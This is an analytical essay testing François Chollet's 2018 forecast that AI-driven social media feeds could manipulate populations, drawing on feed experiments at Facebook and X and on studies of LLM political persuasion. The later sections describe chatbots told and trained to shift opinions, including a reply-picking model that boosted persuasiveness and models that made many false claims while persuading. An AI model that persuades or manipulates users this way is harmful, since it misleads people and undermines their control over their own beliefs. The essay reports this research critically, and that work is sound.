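# François Chollet's 2018 forecast that AI-driven mass manipulation is the real danger

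## What did Chollet predict in 2018?

In March 2018 François Chollet, a French software engineer and artificial intelligence (AI) researcher at Google, argued that the AI danger people should fear was the manipulation of whole populations through social media. He wrote that software choosing what each person reads could steer what millions of people believe, even without superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across almost all intellectual work. He made the case in a Twitter thread on 21 March and in an essay on the publishing site Medium, "What worries me about AI". This account draws on the thread as printed in the press, published summaries of the essay, and a 2019 interview with him.

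Chollet had worked at Google since August 2015. Programmers knew him as the main author of Keras, a free library for building deep-learning systems, which learn patterns from large amounts of data. According to VentureBeat, hundreds of thousands of practitioners used Keras. The Cambridge Analytica scandal prompted his thread. *Is Facebook Really Scarier Than Google?* (Nautilus, 2018) reported that Cambridge Analytica, a data firm that assisted Donald Trump's election campaign, had improperly acquired information on 50 million Facebook users, and that Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had just admitted that his company knew of it in 2015. Chollet worried less about the loss of privacy than about Facebook's use of information as "a psychological control vector".

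### How a feed chooses

His argument concerns recommender systems, the software that chooses and orders what each user sees, such as posts, videos or news. On social media, a chronological feed shows a user posts from the accounts they follow, newest first, while an algorithmic feed shows posts in an order set by a recommender system. Engineers build that system to maximise a quantity called its objective function, which on social media is usually engagement, meaning clicks, likes, replies and viewing time.

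Companies have other goals, such as revenue and users who come back next month. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* explains that nobody can measure how a single post affects those goals, but whether a user clicks on it is known immediately. YouTube optimizes for expected watch time. In 2018 Facebook introduced a formula named "meaningful social interactions". For each post, the system estimates the probability that the user will like it, comment on it or react in some other way, multiplies each probability by a weight that engineers have set, adds the results and adjusts the total for how close the user is to the poster.

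Suppose, for example, that a like counts for 1 point and a comment for 10. A holiday photograph with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment scores 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. A quarrelsome political post with a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a comment scores 0.05 + 0.4 = 0.45, so it ranks higher in the feed, even though nobody at the company decided to favour quarrels. Facebook meant its formula to show people more from friends and family. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay, posts that provoked outrage and division gained reach instead.

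### From choosing posts to steering people

The thread, which National Herald printed in *Google staffer’s Twitter appeal to not help Facebook’s scary AI research*, opens with two long-term trends. People spend more and more of their lives consuming and producing information online, and AI keeps getting more capable. Both trends involve the feed, which determines which articles people read, whose opinions they come across, and who sees their posts and therefore whose reactions they get. Chollet argued that, over many years, this gives the company that runs the feed power over "who we become".

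He then described the feed as an engineering problem. Facebook could both measure its users in detail and choose what they saw, which made the feed well suited to reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which software learns by trial and error which actions bring the highest reward. The software would observe a person's opinions and mood, choose the next post, and receive a reward for any movement towards the opinion the operator wanted. It would then adjust to the person's reaction and repeat the process, creating a manipulation loop. In *François Chollet*, a 2019 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he added that an operator could run the loop continuously and on entire populations at once.

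Chollet thought human psychology made mass manipulation easier. He borrowed the term "vulnerability" from computer security, where it means a known flaw that lets an attacker take over a system. Software makers patch such flaws, but nobody can patch the mind, which he described as "a static, vulnerable system" facing ever better attacks. His essay listed five of these vulnerabilities, and the blog post *Understanding Persuasion in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* reproduces the list. A feed could show a view only alongside markers of the user's own identity, so that siding with it feels natural. It could reward a user's post with approval, or punish it with criticism. It could over-represent the friends who hold a view, which makes the view look more popular than it is. Fifth, it could tailor content to the individual by finding material that had already shifted people with a similar psychological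 profile, and in the long run it might write such material from scratch.

Chollet's clearest example, which he worked through in the interview, is reward and punishment. Suppose a user writes a post in favour of a new tax. An operator who wants that belief to spread shows the post to people who agree with it, and their likes strengthen the user's belief. An operator who wants the belief to fade shows the post to opponents, who attack it. The operator changes only who sees the post, without deleting or forging anything, and every reaction can be sincere and come from a real person. Chollet was careful to say that after such attacks the user will "at the very least" think twice before posting such a thing again, and will "maybe" stop believing it. An experiment could easily find the first effect without the second.

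The example also assumes an operator with a political aim. Chollet said in 2019 that the algorithms had no explicit political goal, though a totalitarian government that took over a platform could give them one. He saw harm even without such a takeover, in maximising something as seemingly innocent as engagement. He argued that false news draws more clicks than true news because its inventors can make it as outrageous as they like.

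Most recommender systems of the time did not run the whole loop either. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports that they estimated immediate engagement and left out the long-term effects of recommendations on behaviour, and it proposes reinforcement learning as a way to include those effects. The older kind of system predicts the next click without planning a series of posts to change a person. Companies have since moved some way towards planning. At Meta, Facebook's parent company, Zhu, Nikulkov and colleagues tested a new method on a live recommender system with billions of impressions a day. They judged it by long-term engagement rather than by its effect on opinion, and it beat the existing method.

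Recommender systems are also weak at predicting individual behavior. According to a Knight First Amendment Institute essay, users engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. The systems are far more accurate about people in the aggregate, according to the same essay, and their power lies there. This matters for Chollet's forecast because an operator who wants to sway a population does not need to be right about each person in it.

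### Why it had not happened yet

Chollet argued that mass control was already possible in theory but had not ended the world because "we're really bad at AI". Until 2015, he wrote, all ad targeting ran on logistic regression, a simple statistical method that turns a weighted sum of facts about a person into the probability of a click. Only the biggest companies had since switched to more advanced methods, which was why so many online ads seemed irrelevant. The bots that hostile states used to sway public opinion contained little or no AI. Deep learning had begun to reach feeds and ad networks only around 2016, and Facebook was investing heavily in it.

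This is somewhat at odds with his statement that the threat "does not necessarily require very advanced AI". The two are consistent if AI becomes dangerous somewhere above logistic regression and well below superintelligence, but that is a wide range, and he did not say where in it the danger begins. His explanation also assumes that weak technology was the only obstacle. The Verge's *If Facebook controls your mind*, a rebuttal from the same month, offered another explanation, that people's political views are hard to change.

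### Facebook, Google and a conflict of interest

Chollet ended the thread by appealing to AI researchers not to work for Facebook or take part in its research ecosystem. He worked for Facebook's rival Google, and VentureBeat told its readers to consider the source, since both companies used AI to serve content and hired much of the world's AI talent.

The journalist Glenn Greenwald, a critic of mass surveillance, praised and shared the thread but added that Google, too, was "a major exploiter of artificial intelligence" and that outsiders could see and check little of what it did. In remarks that Nautilus collected, Chollet called this "the laziest kind of thinking" and replied that two companies are not equivalent just because both are large and work in technology. He said that only Facebook had an opaque algorithmic feed as its product, a record of large-scale experiments on mood and opinion,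 a part in an election scandal and "morally bankrupt leadership". He saw almost none of this threat in Google, Amazon or Apple. He thought Twitter might pose the same danger in theory but was almost entirely free of it in practice. He said he had deliberately chosen to work at Google and would have left Facebook in 2017 if he had worked there.

The reply is less convincing than it sounds. Scandals and bad leadership concern how a company behaves, and The Verge pointed out that one bad leader could put Google or Amazon in the same trouble. The Chinese trade-press writer Bot asked in *Keras作者François Chollet* whether Google could really be so innocent when it held the largest share of the American internet advertising market. The mechanism itself was also present at Twitter, which had ranked its feed by algorithm since 2016, and at Google, which owned YouTube. The Verge noted that YouTube's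 recommender system routinely led viewers to extremist content without anyone intending it.

Chollet gave a reason for suspicion by asking what a company would use reinforcement learning for "when your product is a newsfeed". Nine months later, *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, 2018) reported live experiments with reinforcement learning on YouTube. In the 2019 interview, Chollet used YouTube and Twitter as examples of services that should give their users more control.

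### The remedy

According to the web article *Algorithms at your service, not you at theirs*, Chollet's essay argues that an AI interface to information can do a great deal of good as long as the user controls the algorithm's objectives and uses it as a tool, much like a search engine. Chollet did not want people to give up algorithmic feeds. He asked engineers to build products that give users this control and to refuse to build any that don't.

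In the interview, Chollet explained that users would control an algorithm by stating what they wanted to achieve, without having to adjust dozens of technical settings. A YouTube user might ask the system to maximise how fast they learn about a subject, taking the accuracy of the videos into account, instead of how long they watch. Users could also switch to another algorithm if they felt manipulated. He did not think "like" and "dislike" buttons were enough, because they record what a user enjoyed but don't change the objective the company set. He also rejected the idea that companies should steer people towards good ends, which he called "a very totalitarian mindset".

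His interviewer, Lex Fridman, objected that someone still has to decide what "learning" means, and said he had himself learned a lot from a documentary about the flat-Earth theory. Chollet answered that this was mostly a problem of interface design. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because whoever turns "learning" into a number that software can maximise has made a choice on the user's behalf. Chollet also said the remedy was "probably never going to happen". *Better Feeds*, a 2025 report from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, has since recommended a milder version, in which platforms offer users a choice of recommender systems, at least one of them designed for long-term value to the user. The company would still decide which systems to offer.

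### Five claims to check

The thread, the essay and the interview together yield five claims that evidence can bear on.

1. Feeds can steer political belief at scale. Whoever decides for years what people see is "in effect in control" of their politics.
2. Better AI will remove the bottleneck. Manipulation was feeble in 2018 because the technology was, and progress in AI would make it strong.
3. Facebook is the special case, and the other large technology companies hardly share the danger.
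4. Objectives set by users are the cure.
5. This danger deserves more worry than superintelligence. "If there's one AI risk you should be worried about, this is it," runs one of the opening tweets that Bot reprinted.

The fifth claim is best read as one about the near and medium term, because in 2019 Chollet declined to say what the dangers of AI would be in 50 or 100 years. He did doubt that there would be an intelligence explosion, in which AI able to improve AI would gain ability at an accelerating rate.

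He gave no date or probability for any of the five, and he set no threshold for what would count as control. Without a date, a defender can always say the danger is still coming. The missing threshold is a bigger problem, because if a feed moves opinion by a point or two, one reader will see the start of mass control and another will see a refutation. He wrote that control was possible "in theory" in 2018 and that the weakness of AI "may be about to change", which gives only a rough idea of timing but suggests years more than decades. Evidence can show how large the effects are and whether they have grown as AI has improved, but it can't clearly confirm or refute the predictions.

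## Did social media feeds gain control over what people believe?

In March 2018, The Verge responded to Chollet by arguing that minds are hard to change. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told the site that by one estimate an additional ad shifts the votes of about two people in 10,000. The article added that Chollet's argument would be truly frightening only if people got all their news from Facebook. It also noted that polarisation had grown fastest among elderly Americans, who were the least likely to use the internet.

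Nyhan's figure concerns television. He had used it a month earlier in The New York Times' *Fake News and Bots May Be Worrisome* (2018), and it matches what Spenkuch and Toniatti found in *Political Advertising and Election Results* (2018). They compared neighbouring counties that belong to different television markets and so receive different numbers of campaign ads. Where people saw about 22 more ads for one presidential candidate than for the other, the gap between the candidates' vote shares moved by about half a percentage point, or roughly two votes in 10,000 per ad. Much of that shift came from changes in who voted, so not all of it reflects people changing their minds.

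A television channel is a closer comparison to a social media feed than a thirty-second ad is, because Chollet was writing about years of exposure. Spenkuch and Toniatti cite an earlier finding that when local cable networks added Fox News, a conservative channel, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by about half a percentage point. An effect of that size can decide a close election, but it is far too small to show control over what people believe.

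Political ads in the feed have been no more effective than ads on television. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues removed political ads from the feeds of a random subset of 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users for the six weeks before the 2020 US election. They detected no effect on political knowledge, polarisation, turnout or opinions of the candidates. Campaigns had aimed most of the presidential ads at their own supporters, often to raise money, so there were few people for the ads to persuade.

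In the thread that National Herald printed, Chollet offered as evidence that Facebook had managed to control "the moods and decisions of unwitting users" by adjusting their feeds. The best-known experiment of this kind, which Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published in 2014, covered 689,003 users for one week in January 2012. When Facebook held back some of the cheerful posts in a user's feed, the share of positive words in that user's own posts fell by about 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand. The effect was about 0.02 standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people differ that allows comparison across studies. The researchers counted words and did not ask anyone about their mood or politics. The experiment showed that Facebook could make people write very slightly less cheerfully, and Chollet's word "control" greatly overstates that effect.

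### Switching the algorithm off at Facebook

Much better evidence came from the 2020 US election, when Meta let outside academics run experiments on consenting Facebook and Instagram users. Meta helped design the studies but could not block their findings. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) quotes the project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, who judged the research rigorous but thought Meta had shaped its agenda.

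In the experiment closest to Chollet's claim, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, moved a random group of users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one for three months. According to NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), uncivil posts on Facebook fell by 43%, political posts rose by 15%, and posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 69%, from a base of 2.6% of the feed. Users also spent about a fifth less time on the platform. But Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on political knowledge, disagreement over issues, or affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other.

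A second experiment tested the echo chamber idea, that feeds make people more extreme by showing them only their own side. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) studied 23,377 users. Facebook showed a random half of them less content from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics, reducing its share from 54% to 36%. Eight measures of political attitude showed no detectable change. The experiment was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, and an effect of that size would move an average person from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 55th. In a third experiment, removing all reshared posts cut political news in the feed by more than half without changing attitudes.

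Part of the explanation is that the feed contains little politics. Political posts made up about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw in 2020, and people also hear about politics from television and friends. Even a drastic change to the feed therefore changes only a small part of what a person learns about politics.

The results do not rule out Chollet's forecast. Nyhan and colleagues could not measure how earlier years on Facebook had already affected their participants, and those are the years he was writing about. They looked for a difference between newer and long-time users and found none. For ethical reasons, they also reduced like-minded content rather than increasing it, and they warn that increasing it might have a stronger effect.

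Guess and colleagues also compared the chronological feed with an algorithm that Meta had temporarily altered. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. They estimate that the changes cut untrustworthy sources' share of news views by about 24%, so the algorithm might have compared less favorably at an ordinary time. The episode supports one part of Chollet's argument. Facebook could change what a whole country read within weeks, and the public still does not know exactly when it made most of the changes or what they did.

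### Switching the algorithm on at X

Everyone in the Meta experiment on chronological feeds had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand, so it could show only the effect of switching the algorithm off. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of switching it on as well as off. X, formerly Twitter, lets users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, without the company's help, and 4,965 of them completed the final survey. About three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand, and a quarter the chronological one.

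Among the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became more conservative on current issues. About 25% of them called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. 41% had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33%. On an index of all the questions about policy and current news, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.04 to 0.21. Party allegiance and affective polarisation did not change.

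Switching off the algorithmic feed changed none of these opinions among people who began on it. The researchers attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. X's algorithm adds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Compared with the chronological feed, it showed more political activists (27% of posts against 22%), far fewer news organisations (11% against 27%) and somewhat more conservative content. Some users who saw conservative activists this way began to follow them, so those activists' posts would still appear in their feeds if they turned the algorithm off. Gauthier and colleagues found that, at the end of the experiment, these users' chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of users who had never switched.

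This suggests a second possible explanation for the Meta result. If Facebook's algorithm had already shaped whom people followed and what they thought, removing it for three months would have no detectable effect, just as removing it for seven weeks had none on X. Experiments in which people left the platform, and so also lost the accounts they followed, fit this explanation fairly well. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018, in which leaving Facebook reduced polarisation, and another from 2020, in which it lowered support for Trump, though that effect narrowly missed the researchers' own threshold for significance. But the Meta studies cannot show whether Facebook had such an influence, because the researchers did not switch the algorithm on for people who had lived without it.

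The X experiment also counts against Chollet's assumption that influence builds up steadily over "many years of exposure". If it did, a gap in opinions should have begun to open between people who stayed on the algorithmic feed for another seven weeks and people who left it, but the two groups ended up with the same opinions. An early shift that then levels off would fit the data better, although seven weeks is short and both groups still followed the accounts they had picked up earlier.

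The effect should also be treated with caution because it was found in a fairly small group who had deliberately avoided the default feed and who may differ from other users in ways the survey did not capture. The shift also seems to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. The Verge predicted that algorithms would reinforce people's leanings more easily than reverse them, and this result is closer to that prediction than to Chollet's picture of an operator who can make anyone believe anything.

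### Ranking posts to change how people feel

Neither Facebook nor X was known to be trying to change anyone's opinions in these experiments. Two later teams did try to change people's attitudes, in a direction most people would approve of. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to push down posts on X that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms. Stray, Baker and colleagues report in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) that ten days of this narrowed the gap in people's feelings towards the two parties by 2.1 degrees on a 100-point scale.

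Stray and colleagues then ran a much larger and longer test, using an extension that re-ranked posts on Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 US election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' usual ranking or one of five alternatives. Two alternatives moved constructive posts up the feed, and one of these also moved toxic posts down. A third replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. A fourth recommended posts that broke political stereotypes, such as a liberal figure taking a conservative position, and the fifth inserted news from credible outlets with varied politics.

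Across all five rankers, affective polarisation fell by about 0.03 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to the 51st. On the 100-point scale, the gap between the parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues note that the gap in the United States has widened by about 0.6 degrees a year over the long term, so the rankers reversed roughly two and a half years of that increase. Support for political violence, empathy with the other side and knowledge of the news did not change.

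These figures may understate what a platform could do. The extension worked only on desktop computers and changed the feeds of only a few thousand people. If a platform re-ranked every feed, people would notice which posts now reached an audience and change what they wrote. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* makes the same criticism of the Meta experiment, which could not detect any effect of ranking on what people post. A feed's influence on a whole society could therefore be larger than any experiment on individuals can detect, but nobody has measured how much larger.

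None of these experiments ran Chollet's manipulation loop either. The rankers in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge sorted posts by their content, not by how readers' opinions changed in response. The companies' own algorithms do learn from each user's reactions, but as far as anyone has shown, they learn what holds attention. The experiments are therefore good evidence about existing feeds but much weaker evidence about a feed built to change beliefs.

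### Was Facebook the special case?

The clearest effect of a company's own feed on political opinion was found at Twitter, which Chollet had nearly exempted from his warning. He could fairly reply that Elon Musk had bought Twitter more than six months before the experiment. But The Verge had warned of such a change in ownership, and the change counts against exempting any company because of its current leadership. The feed's tilt to the right may also predate Musk's ownership. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016.

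The experiment cannot show whether anyone at X intended the effect. The algorithm favoured whatever drew reactions. Posts in the algorithmic feed had 13,212 likes on average, against 2,781 in the chronological one. Entertainment accounts gained more space than political activists did, and liberal activists gained space too. If conservative activists happened to write the posts that drew the most reactions, a system built only to maximise engagement would promote them without anyone choosing a political direction. Chollet's argument allows for both this and a deliberate choice by the owner, but only a deliberate choice would amount to control.

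The evidence on Google is more favorable than Chollet's critics expected. Gauthier and colleagues cite several studies of its search engine and of YouTube that found little sign of filter bubbles, in which an algorithm shows people more and more of one side. But Facebook did no worse in the published experiments, so they don't support Chollet's view that Facebook was uniquely dangerous.

### Can users take back control?

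Chollet wanted users to set the objective of their own algorithm, but none of these experiments let them do so. Researchers have instead tested a cruder choice, turning the algorithm off. On X, this did not undo the influence the algorithm had already had, and on Facebook, users saw more posts from untrustworthy sources. Most people leave the algorithm on. Three quarters of the participants in the X study were using the algorithmic feed, which is X's default, when they joined the study.

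The Prosocial Ranking Challenge comes closer to what Chollet had in mind because it replaced engagement with other aims, although researchers chose those aims and participants did not know which ranking they had. Time spent on the platforms changed little. People spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, 0.2 fewer on Reddit and 0.32 more on X. They also reported slightly fewer good experiences, so users may not choose the feed that is better for society, which is a problem for a remedy that relies on their choices.

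The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main criteria by which they rank posts. Bagchi and colleagues add that the Act could let independent researchers audit the algorithms, if regulators enforce it properly. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling the user. A chronological feed satisfies this rule, so platforms do not have to let users set the algorithm's objective. A European who switches to the chronological feed on X also still follows every account that the algorithm led them to follow.

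## Did generative AI supply the persuasive power he feared?

In 2018 Chollet wrote that the bots hostile states were using to try to sway public opinion had almost no AI in them "for now". Large language models (LLMs), which learn from text how to write and converse, have since changed that. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) report in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* that LLMs can write political messages as persuasive as those people write. They had 24 models write 720 messages, which they tested on 25,982 people. Messages from the largest models were only slightly more persuasive than those from models a tenth of their size or smaller, and the gap shrank towards zero once the researchers allowed for whether a message was coherent and on topic. On this evidence, better AI has made propaganda easier to produce without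 making it much more persuasive.

A written message cannot answer a reader's objections, though, and a chatbot can.

### The largest experiment

The main evidence on chatbots comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 LLMs about one of 707 political issues. Each person rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after talking with a model instructed to change their mind. The conversations averaged nine minutes. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in average final opinion between these people and a control group that had no such conversation.

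The average effect was 9.4 points. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people 41% further than a 200-word message the model had written, and between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

Bigger models were slightly more persuasive. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points. Post-training, the further training that shapes how a model behaves, mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size, released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points, more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

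They also tried post-training aimed at persuasion. They trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far each possible reply would shift a person's opinion. At every turn the chatbot generated at least 12 replies, and the second model selected the one it rated most persuasive. Post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. A small, freely available Llama model went from about 6 points to about 9, matching or beating the older version of GPT-4o. Leading commercial models gained only about 0.6 points from the same method. Chollet had worried about a giant company with the best AI in the world, but a group with modest means can apparently build a persuasive chatbot too.

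The model's instructions also affected how persuasive it was. The researchers compared eight instructions, including to tell stories and to appeal to the listener's moral values. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, and was 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could (10.6 points against 8.3).

Many of those factual claims were wrong. The researchers checked 466,769 claims using an LLM with web search, whose ratings largely matched those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but accuracy fell as persuasion rose. The newer GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimate that a chatbot combining every technique they tested would move people by 15.9 points, and those who started out opposed by 26.5, while getting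 about 30% of its claims wrong.

The falsehoods do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that took part in the research, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that a model asked for more and more facts may run out of reliable ones.

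### Voters, campaign ads and petitions

Chatbots changed opinions about well-known politicians much less than opinions about issues. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), chatbots argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election and in the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The American experiment had 2,306 participants. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that support for the candidate the chatbot argued for rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and that about a third of the effect lasted a month. A similar experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs produced shifts of more than 10 points, presumably because people had firmer views of Donald Trump than of psychedelics.

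Two or three points is still more than a typical political ad achieves. Studies that compared chatbots and ads under the same conditions reached different results within a year. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), Chen, Kalla and colleagues found that two of Anthropic's Claude models were about as persuasive as campaign videos. Three of those researchers, Chen, Kalla and Le, then tested newer models from four companies. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a chatbot conversation raised the share of people in favour of giving illegal immigrants cheaper state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video.

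This is the most direct support for Chollet's claim that better AI would bring more persuasive power. But some of the gain may come from length, since the newer chatbots typically wrote 614 words in a conversation, more than twice as many as the earlier ones. A second experiment, in November 2025, used still newer models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their effects on views of the minimum wage ranged from 11 to 17 percentage points, similar to the 12 to 16 points for the models tested that August. The comparison is loose because everyone in the later experiment began by disagreeing with the chatbot, but it shows no gain in persuasion as large as the gain in general ability.

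Because people can change a survey answer without consequence, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, asked people to sign real petitions with their name and email address, on subjects from facial recognition to child poverty. They recruited 14,779 British adults for two experiments. In the second, run in March 2026 with models including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points compared with a chat about a neutral topic. The seven-minute conversations also raised support for the petitions by 0.15 standard deviations. That is about as far as X's algorithmic feed moved the opinions of people who switched it on for seven weeks, although the petition researchers measured opinion immediately after the conversation.

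The techniques that changed the most minds differed from those that gained the most signatures. Facts worked well for changing opinions but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. Signing rose most, by 23.7 points, when the model could choose among all the techniques, such as stirring emotion or helping the person plan when and how to act. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathised with the cause. Much of the effect of television ads likewise came from changing who voted. A chatbot that gets supporters to act could swing an election, but that is a lesser power than controlling what people believe.

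### Facts or psychological profiles?

Chollet expected the persuasive power to come from personalisation, which means fitting a message to what is known about its recipient, including their psychological weaknesses.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested personalisation in three ways. They put people's initial opinions and written reasons into the chatbot's instructions, trained models on that information plus nine demographic and political details, and trained the model that picked replies on the same data. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points, and no version added more than 1. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect much better. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts.

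The reply-picking model is a particularly good test because it comes close to Chollet's manipulation loop. It was trained on recorded changes in opinion and picked replies to produce more of them. Where it clearly worked, the chatbots also made about one more factual claim per conversation. The results give no sign that the training discovered a hidden psychological weakness. But the researchers regard their method as a lower limit on what such training could achieve, because the model could pick only among replies written under the same instructions.

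Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found no clear advantage from personalising political messages. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, they ran experiments on immigration and schools, comparing generic messages from GPT-4 with messages tailored to the reader. Both kinds shifted opinion by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points across the experiments. Each experiment had more than 1,800 participants, enough to detect a difference of 2 points.

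Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, found the opposite. In their experiment, 900 people debated either a human or GPT-4, and some opponents received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. GPT-4 with this information was more persuasive than a human in 64.4% of the debates where the two were not equally persuasive, and it was also more persuasive than GPT-4 without the information. The same data did not make humans more persuasive. The estimate for GPT-4 is imprecise, since the increase in the odds of greater agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 161%. On the topics where people held the strongest opinions, the advantage was not statistically significant. Hackenburg and colleagues had more than eighty times as many participants, so their smaller figure deserves more weight for politics.

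Tailoring may work better outside politics. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 people to rank three comparable stocks, discuss them with an AI that favoured a particular ranking, and rank them again. When the AI fitted its arguments to the person's circumstances and values, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% when it did not. Matching its tone to their personality made no reliable difference. People noticed the tailoring and felt more influenced, but they did not rate the AI as more trustworthy or more correct. A person's circumstances directly affect which investment suits them, but their age and party give a chatbot few new arguments about immigration. That would explain much of the difference between these results and the political ones, though not the result of Salvi and colleagues.

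The findings are mixed even outside politics. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with 407 people, tailoring a message to their interests made an assistant less persuasive unless it also spoke warmly. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised donations in only one of two studies.

The importance of facts is also unsettled. Using the same instruction as Hackenburg and colleagues, Chen, Kalla and Le told their models to rely on facts and found no overall benefit. The instruction made Claude and Grok more persuasive, but it cut GPT-5's effect from about 20 percentage points to 11. The amount of evidence and numbers in a conversation was almost unrelated to how much it persuaded people, while suggestions for concrete action were strongly related. Supplying facts is still the best-supported explanation of how chatbots change opinions,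 but it does not hold for every model.

Chollet could fairly object that none of these experiments gave the AI the years of observed behaviour that Facebook has. A short questionnaire is a poor substitute, and one conversation gives little chance to learn what works on a particular person. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) went somewhat further by having 992 people seek relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some of the chatbots could draw on earlier conversations. How close people felt to the chatbot, and how competent they thought it was, depended more on repeated use than on whether it had any information about them. But the researchers did not try to change anyone's politics, and five days is very short compared with the many years Chollet had in mind.

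Even without a profile, a conversation also contains a small loop in which the user raises an objection, the chatbot answers it, and the user reacts. This may be part of why conversations persuaded more than written messages in the largest experiment, although they also gave the chatbot room for more claims. Argyle and colleagues, however, found no clear advantage for conversation.

### Who will sit and talk?

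Nearly all these experiments paid people to take part, whereas a campaign must first get voters' attention. Tappin (2025) argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that this is the larger obstacle. A message's total effect is the number of people it reaches multiplied by its average effect on each person. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but a very persuasive message is rarely ten times as persuasive as an average one. Differences in reach therefore usually change the total effect more than differences in persuasiveness do.

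Chen and colleagues tried to recruit a real-world audience with an ad on Meta's platforms that offered people a dollar to talk with a political chatbot. Of the 8,253 users who saw the ad, 73 (less than 1%) wrote at least two statements. The researchers estimate that showing it to 130 million American adults would yield about 57,000 votes.

They also estimate that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video ads. That comparison strongly favors chatbots because it assumes that a chatbot would work as well outside the survey as in it, but that an ad would keep only 1% of its effect, the lowest guess among the 12 experts they consulted. At the median guess of 14%, ads would cost about $7 per persuaded voter.

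But most people who use a chatbot did not find it through a campaign's ad. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of 121 million daily users of the main chatbots in March 2025, and Rahman and colleagues report that more than 200 million people a month now ask generative AI for financial advice. Many also ask it for relationship advice or treat it as a companion. The company that runs a popular chatbot already has an audience, as Facebook did in 2018, and could change the chatbot's answers for all its users at once. Reaching people is therefore a serious obstacle for a campaign or foreign government with its own bot, but a much smaller one for that company.

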